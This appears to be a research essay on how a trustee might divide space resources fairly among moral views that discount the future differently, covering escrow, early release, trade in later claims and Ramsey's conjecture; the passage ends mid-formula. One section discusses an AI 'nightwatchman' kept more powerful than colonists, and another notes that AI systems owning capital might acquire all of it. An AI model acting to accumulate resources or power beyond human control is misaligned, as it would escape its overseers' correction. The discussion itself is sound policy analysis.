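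Dworkin allows that compensation might be appropriate if someone's fair share of resources was never put at their disposal. This is the strongest argument for compensating people with time-sensitive views. Patient people can regard a share that arrives in year 1,000 as fully available for their purposes, even if someone else spends it, while for people who care only about those alive today, that share was never available. Disappointed hopes don't entitle anyone to compensation, but a share that always arrives too late to use seems hardly different from one the trustee withheld.

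Dworkin's test for equal shares supports this. According to a summary from Pomona College, he proposes auctioning resources, because giving everyone the same amount of the same things would suit some people's ambitions much better than others'. The auction is meant to leave nobody preferring another person's bundle to their own. In an auction of space, one bidder might buy a nearby asteroid today and another might buy ten galaxies in year 1,000. An escrow with a single date removes all the early lots from the sale, which hurts only the bidders who wanted them.

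### Whether dividing everything now would be neutral

Patient people can make the opposite complaint, because dividing resources now fixes everyone's share according to current beliefs. A view that nobody has thought of yet gets nothing, even if a century of argument would have persuaded half the world of it. And if reflection would teach people to use their galaxies twice as well, those who spend them immediately lose half of what they might have achieved.

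This is a good objection to fixing the percentages now, but a weaker one to releasing the resources. Someone who receives a share today can leave it unused and think for a thousand years, but someone who receives it in year 1,000 has lost the chance to use it earlier. The risk for owners who take time to reflect comes mainly from their neighbours, who may do something irreversible in the meantime, such as running simulations full of suffering. So immediate division isn't neutral in its effects either, but the remedy might be to restrict what early owners do with their shares rather than to make everyone wait.

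### What the loss is measured against

Suppose, for illustration, that two linear views each have a 5% claim. The patient view doesn't discount, and the other discounts at 0.1% a year. If all the resources are released at once in year 1,000, the patient view's share is worth 5% of the value it would place on having everything today. The discounting view's share is worth only 1.8% by the same measure.

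If the alternative was immediate division, the discounting view has lost 63% and the patient view has lost nothing. If the alternative was an unregulated race in which each view could have expected to end up with only 1%, the escrow leaves both better off, though the patient view gains far more. If the alternative was that nobody would ever settle space, everything the two views receive is a gain. A suffering-focused view might see settlement as a loss, because empty galaxies contain no suffering.

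Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty have a similar problem. They ask what one person should do when torn between several moral theories, and some of them picture the theories as bargainers. The deal depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if the bargainers can't agree. Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt note that there is no obvious fact about what would happen, since the bargaining is only a metaphor. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses several of their candidates for the disagreement point, including a lottery whose winner decides everything.

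The lottery is a reasonable model of a race for space, and it puts cautious bargainers at a disadvantage. In Lloyd's example, a theory has a 60% chance of controlling a whole budget, but is so risk-averse that a guaranteed 36% of the money would be just as good. It ends up with only half the money. Satiable views would be in the same position, because one safe solar system is worth much more to them than a small chance of everything. A real race would also favour whoever had the fastest ships. Forethought points out that any bargain depends heavily on who holds power and what would happen without an agreement.

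Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant use a different disagreement point in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Each theory starts with a share of the person's resources, to be spent as that theory recommends unless a deal would be better for every theory involved. For space, the equivalent is immediate division, and holders of a discounting view would then reject any escrow that gave them nothing in return for waiting. This seems the fairest baseline, because it starts from what people are entitled to rather than what they could seize. But immediate division might not have been possible. If the real alternative was a race, holders of the discounting view have lost nothing they would otherwise have had, although they can still object that most of the benefit of avoiding the race went to others.

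Whether a loss from waiting is unfair also depends on the standard of fairness. The table applies three standards to the same pair of views, with immediate division as the baseline.

| Standard | Does 5% each in year 1,000 meet it? | Shares in year 1,000 that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares: equal claims receive equal resources | Yes | 5% each |
| Proportional worth: a 5% claim is worth at least 5% of having everything today, by the view's own standard | Only for the patient view | 5% for the patient view, 13.6% for the discounting view |
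| Equal delay loss: both views lose the same fraction | No | 2.7% for the patient view, 7.3% for the discounting view, so that each loses 46% |

With a discount rate of 1%, the last two standards become absurd. Proportional worth would require about a thousand times the resources within reach. To equalise the delay losses, the trustee would have to give the discounting view all but one part in 21,000 of the pair's resources, and both views would still lose 99.99%. This is an extreme case of the champagne problem. The trustee could also equalise losses by destroying most of the patient view's galaxies, but that would help no one.

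Equal shares has the opposite fault, because an escrow can satisfy that standard even if it pays people after they have died. Proportional worth is a better guide to when the trustee should pay than to how much. If paying earlier would satisfy proportional worth and leave others little worse off, refusing to do so seems unfair, but if only a bigger share would satisfy it, the expensive-tastes objection is much stronger.

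### What people with mistaken views can claim

Time-sensitive views may also be mistaken. Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference, and if they are right, a discounting view's 63% loss isn't a real loss of value. Whether people who hold the view still have a complaint depends on why they had a claim to resources.

A value system's claim to resources might rest on the chance that it is true. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a principle called Proportionality, under which someone with x% confidence in a moral theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. Their example is Jane, who can't decide between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split her fortune between the two. If she maximised expected moral value instead, she could end up giving all her money to deworming with 60%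 confidence in the first theory.

In the bargaining model built on Proportionality, the size of the stakes under a theory makes no difference. If every value in one theory becomes ten times larger, the bargain stays the same. The 10³⁹ lives that a thousand-year escrow might prevent therefore wouldn't entitle a total view to more galaxies. Lloyd denies that stakes can be compared across theories, though critics may think that higher stakes should count for something. Suppose a unit of total happiness matters as much on a total view as a unit of average happiness does on an average view. Quadrupling a population of six billion while halving its average happiness would then matter 12 billion times more on the total view than on the average view, which is hard to believe.

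If a claim to resources rests on the chance that a view is true, it should shrink as evidence against the view builds up, and disappear if someone refutes the view. Lloyd argues that a person's earlier confidence in a theory shouldn't govern her later decisions like a "dead hand". On this account, exposing a mistake through reflection doesn't wrong anybody.

A similar model from Lloyd suggests how long such views should be willing to wait. Two theories can share a budget and reach a compromise worth 900 to each, or they can first pay an infallible oracle to reveal which theory is true. If they pay, the true theory controls the whole budget, which is worth 1,000 minus the fee. In the model, each theory's representative is certain of being right, so both would accept a fee of up to 100.

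A long reflection is like an oracle that takes years to answer. If a view has a 5% claim on the resources now and its representative is certain of winning all of them later, waiting is worthwhile as long as the resources keep more than a twentieth of their value. A view that discounts at 0.1% a year would accept a wait of about 3,000 years, and one that discounts at 1% would accept about 300. These examples overstate the case for waiting, because few people are certain that they are right and no reflection is infallible.

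The claim might rest instead on the people who hold the view. Patten's argument for neutrality is about people's opportunity to pursue their convictions, whether or not those convictions are good. The personal tickets in *AI 2040* are claims of this kind, since a person gets one without showing that their morality is likely to be true. A mistaken person can then have as strong a claim as anyone else, and refuting their view in year 500 doesn't make up for denying them a share they could have used in year 1.

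Both considerations probably matter. A long reflection would have little point if its conclusions didn't affect how people used the galaxies. But a trustee who considered only how likely each view is to be true would have to decide whose confidence counts, because humanity, unlike Jane, has no single set of beliefs.

### Followers lost during the wait

Over a thousand years, a view could lose all its followers. It would keep the same claim if the trustee had fixed the percentages at the start, but it would have no claim if the trustee counted followers at the release date.

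Whether a loss is unfair seems to depend on how the view lost its followers. Suppose a view falls from 5% of people to 1% because most of its followers heard a better argument. Reflection was meant to allow such changes, and giving the view its full 5% share would mean using galaxies for aims that few people still believe in. But suppose the followers died and their children grew up with other ideas for no particular reason. Nobody has learned anything about whether the view is true, so under Proportionality its share shouldn't change. If the claim to that share belonged to the followers, the answer depends on whether the claim ended when they died or passed to successors.

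Rivals who copy themselves could shrink a view's share without persuading anyone. Imagine that 1% of people belong to a group of digital minds that doubles every decade, while the rest of the population stays the same size. After a century the group makes up 91% of the total, and a view once held by 5% of people is held by 0.4%. The proposal to count a person and all their copies as one claimant would solve this, but it doesn't cover parents who have many children and raise them to share their views.

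Counting followers at release would also give people bad incentives during the wait. Groups would gain from recruiting, having more children and using AI assistants to protect believers from doubt, and they would risk losing resources if their members listened to critics. They would also have a reason to rush for converts just before the count. Fixing the percentages now would remove these incentives, but then no argument could change the result.

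One compromise is to fix each person's share now and let its holder redirect it to another view at any time. Resources could then move through persuasion but not through copying. The scheme would need inheritance rules, because without life extension nobody who received a share would live to year 1,000. Without such rules, the dead might control most of the galaxies through their last wishes.

Lloyd would also let changes of mind alter earlier bargains. Suppose a theory gets fewer resources early in return for more later. If the person then loses confidence in that theory, it should lose some of its claim to the later resources. This cheats nobody when the bargain is between parts of one mind. Between groups of people it would often break a promise, so the rule can't simply be applied to an escrow.

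Time-sensitive and satiable views may shrink. Forethought suggests that reflection aided by superintelligence could plausibly make people much more likely to adopt linear views that don't discount. Great wealth could have the same effect, because people who have met their other wants turn to whatever they never get enough of. Patient groups might also grow faster than others by saving more and having more children.

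Reflection is the only one of these causes that gives any reason to think the growing views are right. Forethought warns that faster growth may favour people who are "extremely patient, and totally misguided". There is little sign so far that wealth makes people altruistic. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Reflection may also fail to produce agreement, because people who start with similar views can end up with very different ones if they think for long enough in slightly different directions.

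If the main decisions come soon, patient groups won't have time to outgrow the others, but they would during a long escrow. Suppose the followers of a view discount the future at 0.1% a year and fall from 5% of people to 1% during a thousand-year wait. If the trustee divides the resources by number of followers at release, their claim is worth only about 7% of its original value, because the delay reduces it to 37% and the smaller share reduces it to a fifth of that. If followers changed their minds for good reasons, they can complain only about the delay. If rival groups simply saved more and had more children, the smaller share seems unfair too. After a thousand years, it may be very hard to tell which of these happened.

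## Releasing part of the resources early

A view whose followers will all be dead by year 1,000 gets nothing from a guarantee that its share will still be there. Releasing a small amount of resources today might give those followers most of what they want. A trustee has to decide how much to release, what kind of resources to include, and whether every view should get the same.

When people use resources early, they do so without what reflection would have taught them. Suppose reflection would double the value of every unit to its eventual user. If the trustee holds 100 units until then, they are worth 200. If claimants use 10 units today, the total is 190, which is 5% less. But for a linear view that discounts at 1% a year, nearly all the value comes from what arrives in the first century or so. A small early release therefore loses little value for patient views and is important to impatient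 ones, provided that what people do with the first 10 units doesn't affect the other 90.

### Paying every view equally or paying impatient views first

The simplest early release gives each view the same fraction of its claim on the same day. The trustee doesn't need to know anything about the views, and nobody can complain of favouritism. But this gives early resources to patient views, for which later resources would be just as good, and delays the rest of the impatient views' claims until those resources are worth little by their standards.

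Suppose 100 units are released in ten equal tranches, on the slow schedule that runs from today to year ten billion. Two linear views, A and B, have equal claims. A discounts at 1% a year and B doesn't discount at all. The table shows the present worth of each arrangement to each view, which is the number of units allocated to that view, weighted by its discount factor at each release date.

| How the trustee divides the ten tranches | Present worth to A | Present worth to B |
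|---|---|---|
| Half of every tranche to each view | 6.8 | 50 |
| First tranche to A, other nine to B | 10 | 90 |
| First two tranches to A, other eight to B | 13.7 | 80 |
| First five tranches to A, last five to B | 13.7 | 50 |

If the trustee splits every tranche equally, A gets 5 units today and 5 in year 100, which it values today at about 1.8 units. Its other 40 units arrive so late that A values them at less than a thousandth of a unit in total. B would accept those 40 in exchange for its own 10 units from the first two tranches. The swap doubles the present value of A's share and raises that of B's from 50 to 80.

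A can't do noticeably better than 13.7 on this schedule, because the first two tranches contain only 20 units. A still loses 73% of the value it would get from half of all the resources today, and only a larger early release would reduce that loss. Anyone who insists on equal shares could choose the last row, where each view gets 50 units and B is no worse off than under equal splitting. But the 30 extra units A would get there are almost worthless to it, and B would value them in full.

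Front-loading makes B depend much more heavily on the trust. B gains only if it expects the eight later tranches to be worth more than the first two. If the trust has less than a one-in-four chance of lasting beyond year 100, B would do better with half of every tranche. Over a ten-billion-year schedule, B is worse off if the trust faces a constant yearly chance of collapse above about one in 57,000. On the faster schedule, which ends in year 8,000, the threshold is one in 2,500. A's present holders also have almost no reason to protect the trust once they have received their two tranches.

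A's later holders also lose. If the claim belongs to a succession of people who each care most about their own time, equal splitting gives them 50 units over the whole schedule, while front-loading gives them 20, all within the first century. The trustee could keep one unit of each later tranche for A's successors. Present holders would still get 13.7, and B would have 72 instead of 80. That tradeoff seems reasonable because it keeps one generation from spending everyone else's share.

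### What an early payment has to contain

The example assumes that A can use each unit on the day it arrives, but almost no resources beyond Earth can be used that soon. An eight-billionth of the Sun's output is about 2,600 times as much energy as humanity now uses, but it can't help a hospital patient until somebody builds collectors and turns the energy into something useful. To relieve present suffering, the early release has to consist of treatment, food and housing, or money to buy them. It also has to reach the people who are suffering, many of whom won't hold the view whose claim it comes from. Animals can't hold claims, so a trustee would have to spend their part for them, for instance on replacing factory farms.

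*Introducing Plan A* describes payments that would meet many of these needs without using the galaxies' resources. In the scenario, a "citizen's dividend" starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Superintelligence and the division of space come only in 2040 or later. If things went that well, most people alive today would need little from the trust. But the scenario is deliberately optimistic, and a scheme that relied on the dividend would fail these people if it were never paid. It would be safer to spend the first tranche on basic goods before anything else, unless people already have them.

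People who want new lives to begin soon could look to nearby stars or to habitats in the solar system. Roughly 1,250 stars lie within 50 light-years, and at Bostrom's low estimate of ten billion people each, they could support about 12 trillion. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 500 years to reach the farthest of them, and someone who discounts at 1% a year would give lives that begin then 0.7% of full weight. Habitats in the solar system might have inhabitants within decades, so they are worth far more to that person. Someone who wants early settlement as protection against catastrophe might prefer the stars, because a single war could destroy every habitat around the Sun.

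People with suffering-focused views may want very few resources early. Research into which minds can suffer, and how to tell, might help them more than a galaxy would, especially if the results were ready before other claimants started to populate their galaxies.

### Early owners who outgrow everyone else

A might also invest its early tranche instead of using it up. Investing makes sense for a view that discounts at 1% a year whenever its holdings grow faster than that, and they could grow far faster in the decades after advanced AI. If A spent nothing for a century, it could have more ships, factories and weapons than anyone else when the later tranches were released.

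If everybody's holdings grow at the same constant rate, an early lead stays the same in proportion. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, because owners can turn output into more AI labour, which produces more output. It uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. Suppose, for illustration, that A starts with 60% of all output and B with 40%, and that k is such that A's output would become infinite in year 100. A's share reaches 86% by year 90 and 98% by year 99. Physical limits would stop the growth before year 100, but perhaps not before A was strong enough to take whatever it wanted.

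One objection to this story, which Forethought finds fairly convincing, is that laggards can copy the leader's technology. A leader could probably still outgrow the others, but only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. Trade helps the laggards too, because a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. Releasing equal amounts to 20 views would keep each far below half, whereas front-loading could give a few impatient views control of all the early industry in space.

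However, people who receive equal payments could still form coalitions. In Forethought's example, 51 people out of 100 join together to outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. People might refuse to join for fear of being left out in the next round. But Forethought thinks a shared ideology could overcome that fear, and people who share a moral view often share an ideology.

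The trustee can fix each view's percentage of the later tranches so that growing faster doesn't earn anyone a bigger claim, but this doesn't prevent seizure by force. Releasing medicine and other goods that people use up leaves holders with less to invest. Where the early release includes industry, the trustee could limit how large any holder's industry becomes. *Introducing Plan A* has a similar rule for countries. Its scenario confines AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, because if one economy grew by 150% a year and another of the same initial size grew by 100%, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years.

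In space, the limit could apply to how much of the Sun's output each holder collects. Collectors on that scale are hard to hide, so people could probably enforce the limit within the solar system. It would be much harder to limit what people know or how they improve their own minds. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* proposes adjusting later rounds for such advantages, but this requires a way to measure them, which nobody has yet.

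### Views that pretend to be impatient

If people with impatient values receive resources first, people with patient values may claim to be impatient. *AI 2040* reserves a tenth of the resources for people who behaved altruistically, and the same critic objects that such a reward seems unusually easy to game. Giving people resources early for being impatient might have the same problem.

In the two-view example, though, B's supporters have no reason to lie. If they claimed to discount at 1%, the trustee would treat both views alike, and B would get 50 units again instead of 80. The trustee doesn't need to ask what anyone believes, because it can offer supporters of each view a choice between 20 units from the first two tranches and 80 from the rest. A's supporters will choose the 20 and B's the 80.

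This stops working if early resources can multiply. B would do better to take the 20 units if it could turn them into more than 80, and growth of 2% a year quadruples a holding in about 70 years. Limiting reinvestment therefore also helps deter groups from feigning impatience. Providing the resources in kind helps too, since a group that wants only distant galaxies has little use for hospital beds. But a group that already funds hospitals can accept free ones and move its own money elsewhere.

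A bigger problem may be that too many views really are impatient. On the slow schedule, any linear view that discounts at more than about 0.0017% a year would favor the 20 early units. On the faster schedule, the threshold is about 0.04%. The median philosopher in the survey by Nesje and colleagues, with a rate of 0.075%, would choose the early units on both schedules. If most views did the same, each would get only a small share of the early tranches.

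Finer choices would help the trustee keep the first two tranches for the views that lose most by waiting, without having to judge anyone's sincerity. For example, a view that discounts at 0.075% gives a unit in year 1,000 about 47% of full weight, so it would rather have three units then than one now, while view A would still take the one now.

### Settlements that nobody can undo

Early settlement could defeat the purpose of waiting. Nobody can catch a ship that has left at almost the speed of light, and its passengers' descendants might occupy stars that the trustee meant to hold for thousands of years.

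The simplest remedy is to keep early releases within the solar system. Forethought suggests that new space laws could require international agreement for travel beyond it, or allow only missions that others have verified to be scientific. It also recommends explicitly temporary arrangements. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years, which came into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms would expire helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

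An early holder could get a lease that ends unless the trustee renews it. This would work well for mines and power stations, but less well for places where people live. If a million people have been born in a habitat by the time its lease runs out, evicting them would be a serious wrong, and probably nobody would do it. It would be more realistic to require settlers to accept rules made later about what they build and how they treat one another.

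For settlements around other stars, Forethought proposes putting an AI "nightwatchman" on every probe. The system would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony, stop further probes from leaving without a copy of it, and change its rules when legitimate authorities told it to. This would make settlement partly correctable, although a new rule would take 50 years to reach a colony 50 light-years away.

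The proposal isn't much help with the first tranche and seems better suited to releases a century or more from now. Forethought says that people should decide on the nightwatchman's design and rules after careful reflection, and perhaps delay expansion until technology is close to its limits. A bug in identical nightwatchmen could endanger every settled star, while using many different designs makes it more likely that one of them has a fatal flaw. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the systems enforced only a narrow code.

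Some damage might spread beyond the settlement where it starts. An example is false vacuum decay, in which a bubble that destroys all particles expands at the speed of light. Nobody knows whether physics allows anyone to trigger this. If it does, a single reckless group with a tiny early share could destroy everything the trustee still held, even if the share was leased and the release was small. Preventing this would require extremely reliable monitoring of dangerous experiments.

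### Early projects that other views find terrible

One group may use resources released early in a way that another group considers catastrophic. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives deep ecologists and animal welfarists as an example of groups with conflicting values. Deep ecologists might build a continent-sized habitat for wild animals. Animal welfarists would object that millions of those animals would starve or be eaten alive, and putting the habitat far away wouldn't reduce their suffering.

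The trustee would block too much by letting the holders of each view veto the others' early projects. Some people think wild nature is full of horrors, and others would find life in a completely managed environment a kind of torture. Each group could prevent the other from ever starting its projects.

The bans on torture and slavery in *AI 2040* would block far less, but they are hard to define. One problem is deciding what counts as a negative experience. Another, raised in the scenario's space supplement, is whether pain is more acceptable when it is necessary for a strongly positive life. Some people would also want to ban brainwashing, which is probably even harder to define.

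The bans can still be useful despite hard cases. Courts already enforce laws against torture and slavery without a theory of negative experience, because the victims are human beings and much of the abuse is easy to recognise. Digital minds are more difficult, because nobody knows how to tell whether a simulated creature is suffering, and its owner could design it to report that it was happy. *Carving up the future*, a forum post that argues for a minimal moral floor, suggests that nearly everyone could agree now to rule out designing minds to lie about their suffering, along with immortal sadistic dictators and forcing people to live forever. A ban on deceptive minds would make a ban on torture easier to enforce, but inspectors would still have to work out whether minds that sincerely reported or denied pain were right.

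Commenters on *AI 2040* also object that AI systems able to define torture precisely could probably answer most other moral questions soon afterwards, so it is unclear why anyone should divide up resources before then. This seems right for distant galaxies, because a view that discounts at 1% a year loses only about 5% if the answers take five more years. But many patients can't wait five years, and treating them doesn't depend on a theory of digital suffering. If AI systems turn out to be poor at philosophy, the definitions could take generations, which would strengthen the case for releasing some resources earlier.

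A trustee can avoid much of the problem by listing what early holders may do and leaving everything else for later. The list could begin with helping people who already exist and building habitats where humans live under ordinary human rights law. It could exclude new wild animal populations and digital minds until people understand them better.

The restriction would mostly hurt people who want as many happy lives as possible, as soon as possible. On Bostrom's estimates, an average star could run about 10²⁵ digital minds but support only ten billion biological humans. On a linear view that values both kinds of life equally, the restriction removes all but one part in 10¹⁵ of what early settlement could achieve. People who hold this view could fairly say they had received almost nothing. The trustee would still have a good reason to refuse them, because if those 10²⁵ minds turned out to be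 miserable, they too would consider the result a catastrophe.

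## Selling later claims and enlarging later shares

If the slow schedule releases resources in ten equal tranches, 80% of every claim arrives in year 1,000 or later, when the present holders of an impatient view can get almost nothing from it. They could sell that part of the claim to someone patient. Alternatively, the trustee could keep the same dates and promise impatient views a larger share when the resources arrive.

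### Trade between patient and impatient views

Ord uses the term moral trade for exchanges that are worthwhile because the parties' moral views differ. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering in return, both think the world has improved.

Differences in pure time preference could motivate the same kind of deal, even in a technologically advanced society. Forethought points out that some groups might want tradeable goods soon, for instance to help people alive at the time, while others wouldn't care when they got theirs. Investors today also trade because they disagree about what will happen, but such trades might be rarer if everyone had superintelligent advice.

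The earlier example of two equal claimants, A (which discounts at 1% a year) and B (which doesn't discount), shows how much each could gain from trading early claims against later ones. Each starts with 5 units from every tranche. Suppose A sells all its later claims for B's half of the first tranche. A then has 10 units today and nothing afterwards, which raises the present worth of its holdings from about 6.8 to 10. B gives up 5 units and receives 45, which raises its total from 50 to 90. The table compares this deal with others, all of them illustrative.

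| What A sells | What B pays | Present worth to A | Present worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 6.8 | 50 |
| All later claims | 1.9 units today | 6.9 | 93.1 |
| All later claims | Its half of the first tranche | 10 | 90 |
| Claims from year 1,000 onwards | Its half of the first tranche | 11.8 | 85 |
| Claims from year 1,000 onwards | Its half of the first two tranches | 13.7 | 80 |

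Every deal in the table is voluntary, since each leaves both sides better off by their own standards. But when A sells everything for B's half of the first tranche, B gains 80% and A only 46%. A would have 50 units' worth if the trustee released everything today, and even after this deal it has only a fifth of that.

A could get a much worse price, because the two sides value late resources so differently. A's present holders would sell all 40 units due in year 1,000 or later for about a four-thousandth of a unit today, while B would give up to a full unit today for each of them. The two sides have to bargain over a price within that range, and bargaining favors the more patient side. If they haggle for ten years, B loses nothing, but A loses almost a tenth of what it hopes to gain.

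The seller does better if many patient holders bid against one another. They will then offer everything they have in the first two tranches, and A reaches 13.7, as much as it would get if the trustee front-loaded its share. Each late unit then trades for about 0.17 of a unit today. This still only doubles A's worth. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a similar limit for two partners who blend the goods each of them values. If both value resources linearly, trade can at most double what each achieves.

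Two patient linear views would have no reason to trade earlier claims for later ones with each other. Forethought thinks mutual gains from trade are especially unlikely if most people's views are linear and don't discount. An impatient seller might still do well in a world with many patient buyers.

### What buyers can pay with

In these deals, B trades away early resources. An escrow with a single release in year 1,000 provides no early resources, so patient buyers would have to trade wealth they already own on Earth.

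The world's assets are worth roughly $500 trillion. If people exchanged all of them for the 20 billion Milky Ways' worth of matter within reach, each galaxy would sell for $25,000, and an equal share per person, two and a half galaxies, would sell for about $62,500. If patient buyers were 5% of people and owned 5% of the wealth, and everyone else wanted to sell, the buyers could pay each seller only about $3,300, even if they spent everything they had.

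A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that there is enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell their tickets. Whether this is right depends on the lowest price people would accept. If nobody sold for less than $100,000, the same buyers could buy out only 3% of humanity. But someone who cares only about people alive today has reason to accept any price for a galaxy that arrives in a thousand years. Such people could still sell if money were short, but they would get less for their tickets. $3,300 could save the life of someone with an untreated infection, though it would do little for someone who needs years of expensive care.

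With a citizen's dividend as large as the one in *Introducing Plan A*, buyers could pay far more for later claims, and most sellers would no longer need the money.

Buyers also have to believe that the trustee will deliver. Paying 5 units today for 45 later ones is worthwhile for B only if the chance that its title survives is above one in nine. *dos capital*, a critical response to predictions about wealth after full automation, questions whether private property would be respected indefinitely on the scale of galaxies. A very low price adds to the risk, since a future government might cancel the sale as obviously unfair. A loses nothing from this uncertainty after being paid, so holders who doubt that property in space will be respected have an extra reason to sell quickly.

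A view's supporters also need a definite share to sell. If some future process decides who gets each later portion, A's supporters can sell only a chance of receiving one, and the sale might destroy that chance. Once they had taken the money and died, a panel meeting in year 1,000 would have little reason to award their view anything, and B's supporters would have paid for nothing. B's supporters also might not want to buy, because if they are sure that reflection will prove them right, they expect to get A's share for free.

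Deals that depend on what the parties do after the exchange are much harder to enforce. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to use some of his resources to create matter in a state of bliss if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. From far away, Earl might be unable to tell whether Andy's computers are running his copies or blissful minds. If Andy cheated, Earl might find out only after keeping his own side of the bargain for two million years. A simple sale of a dated claim avoids this problem, because the seller gets paid at the start and the trustee transfers the title. But if A sold on condition that B never created suffering minds, someone would have to inspect B's galaxies for as long as the condition lasted. Forethought suggests letting the AI nightwatchman on each probe monitor such contracts.

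Trade also creates opportunities for threats. In an example from Forethought, Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Bob may lose most of what he has even if Alice never hurts an animal. Patient people with influence over an escrow could make a less overt threat by saying they will vote for a later release date. If the second tranche moved from year 100 to year 200, it would be worth 63% less to A, while B would lose nothing. A would then accept a lower price, so a market in later claims works much better if nobody can easily change the release dates.

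### Whether the most patient end up owning everything

Economists have studied a slower version of this process since 1928, when Frank Ramsey conjectured that if households differ in patience, the patient ones will eventually own all the capital. Hayashi (2020) explains the reasoning in *Investment in time preference and long‑run distribution*. A household whose discount rate is above the interest rate spends too much to maintain its wealth, while one whose discount rate is below it saves and grows richer. As capital accumulates, the return on it falls until it matches the discount rate of the most patient household. Every other household's discount rate is then above the interest rate, so its wealth shrinks regardless of its earnings or initial wealth.

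Robert Becker confirmed a version of the conjecture in 1980 for a model in discrete time. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramseyʼs conjecture*, confirmed it for continuous time, assuming a fixed number of households that cannot borrow. In their model, the economy always approaches the same steady state, and the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, rather than only approaching full ownership.

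Suppose everyone earns the same return and each household spends a yearly fraction of its wealth equal to its discount rate. The wealth of a household that discounts at 0.1% then grows about 1% a year faster than that of a household that discounts at 1.1%. If they start with equal wealth, the patient household is 2.7 times as rich after one century and nearly 150 times as rich after five centuries.

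In some models, the most patient households don't end up owning everything. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) assume that new households keep arriving with no capital and that existing households ignore them. The economy may still settle into the state Ramsey predicted, where the most patient households own all the capital, or it may settle into one where less patient households keep some. Public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital can move it out of Ramsey's state. A long escrow would have newcomers too, because nearly everyone alive at the later release dates would have been born after the trustee fixed the shares. Whether they can ever own part of a galaxy may therefore depend as much on taxes and subsidies as on how patient they are.

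In these models, households without capital can live on their wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that full automation would remove this protection. Until now, when rich people saved more, the extra machines needed workers, which raised wages and lowered the return on capital. Once machines can do all the work, more saving would no longer do either. Nearly everything would then go to the people who were richest at the time of the transition, or their heirs, especially those who saved most and invested for the long run. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality could settle at about 0.95 on the Gini scale, where 1 means that one person receives all the income. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The essay concludes that only a steeply progressive global tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality,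 unless the rich became more generous than they have ever been.

*dos capital* objects that this forecast assumes AI systems won't own much capital. If they could own it, they would probably earn the best returns and end up with all of it. AI systems, rather than people with patient moral views, might then be the most patient buyers of galaxies.

Whether such an outcome would be unfair is a separate question. Hayashi notes that it is efficient, and that if households begin with equal capital and earnings, none would prefer another's whole lifetime plan. The impatient households enjoyed more of their wealth early. But this compares the plans only at the outset, and how unequal people end up may also matter. If a household is a family, nobody in it chose which generation to be born into or how impatient their ancestors were. A's supporters in year 1,000 could make the same complaint about the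 people who sold their share.

Impatience may also result partly from having little. In Hayashi's model, households can spend money on becoming more patient, for instance through education. Those that start with enough wealth and patience build up both, while the others stop investing in patience, save less and lose what they have. If moral communities behaved similarly, selling early at a low price could make A's successors even keener to sell whatever remained.

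### Free sale, waiting periods and bans

*AI 2040* lets people exchange their tickets for assets on Earth. Its space supplement considers making them wait before they can sell, but describes even this as somewhat paternalistic. The critic who wants most shares to stay open for later rounds would go further and make them inalienable, so that holders could not sell a share, borrow against it or lease it out for a thousand years.

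The critic bases this warning on what happened in Russia after the fall of the Soviet Union, when the government gave ordinary people vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people sold them cheaply, and within ten years a few owners controlled much of the economy. The law already prevents some similar sales, such as those of organs and, in the United States, of Social Security benefits and most pension rights.

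Rules like these make sense when sellers don't know what they are giving up or will later regret the sale. A young person who sold two galaxies for a car and then lived for 1,400 years might well wish that someone had forbidden it. But somebody who cares only about people now alive and sells a claim due in year 1,000 isn't making a mistake by their own standards, because they are getting something for resources that would otherwise be worthless to them. A ban removes the only way a distant claim could help the people they care about.

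The critic compares the ban on selling galaxies to the ban on selling oneself into slavery, because galaxies determine how long their owners can live. This argument is persuasive if the owner will be alive to use her galaxies. If she will die 900 years before the release, the ban protects her heirs and future equality but leaves her worse off. The critic also expects almost everyone to find some use for a share, even if only to mine it and send the output home. That may be true of resources people already control, but nobody can mine a galaxy that the trustee still holds.

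Waiting periods have a milder form of the same problem. If people must wait 20 years before selling, someone who discounts at 1% a year loses 18% of the value of the sale. For a patient with ten years to live, the wait is as bad as a permanent ban. The trustee could exempt people who are old or seriously ill, but they are also the most likely to accept a bad price.

One compromise is to forbid the sale of anything due within the seller's likely lifetime and allow the sale of anything later. The seller would then not live to see the sold claims fall due, though life extension would steadily widen the ban. Another is to limit how much of a claim anyone can sell. Suppose A may sell only half of its claims from year 1,000 onwards, so that 20 units stay with its successors. If B still gives up its half of the first tranche, A's present holders get 11.8, the same as if they had sold all 40. B ends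 up with 65 instead of 85, which is still more than the 50 it started with. The buyer therefore bears most of the loss from protecting A's successors, as long as buyers compete hard enough to keep offering the same total for fewer claims.

### How much larger a later share would have to be

The trustee could instead compensate impatient views for waiting by giving them more. If a linear view discounts at a yearly rate r, a release in year t must be larger by a factor of

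M = (1 + r)ᵗ

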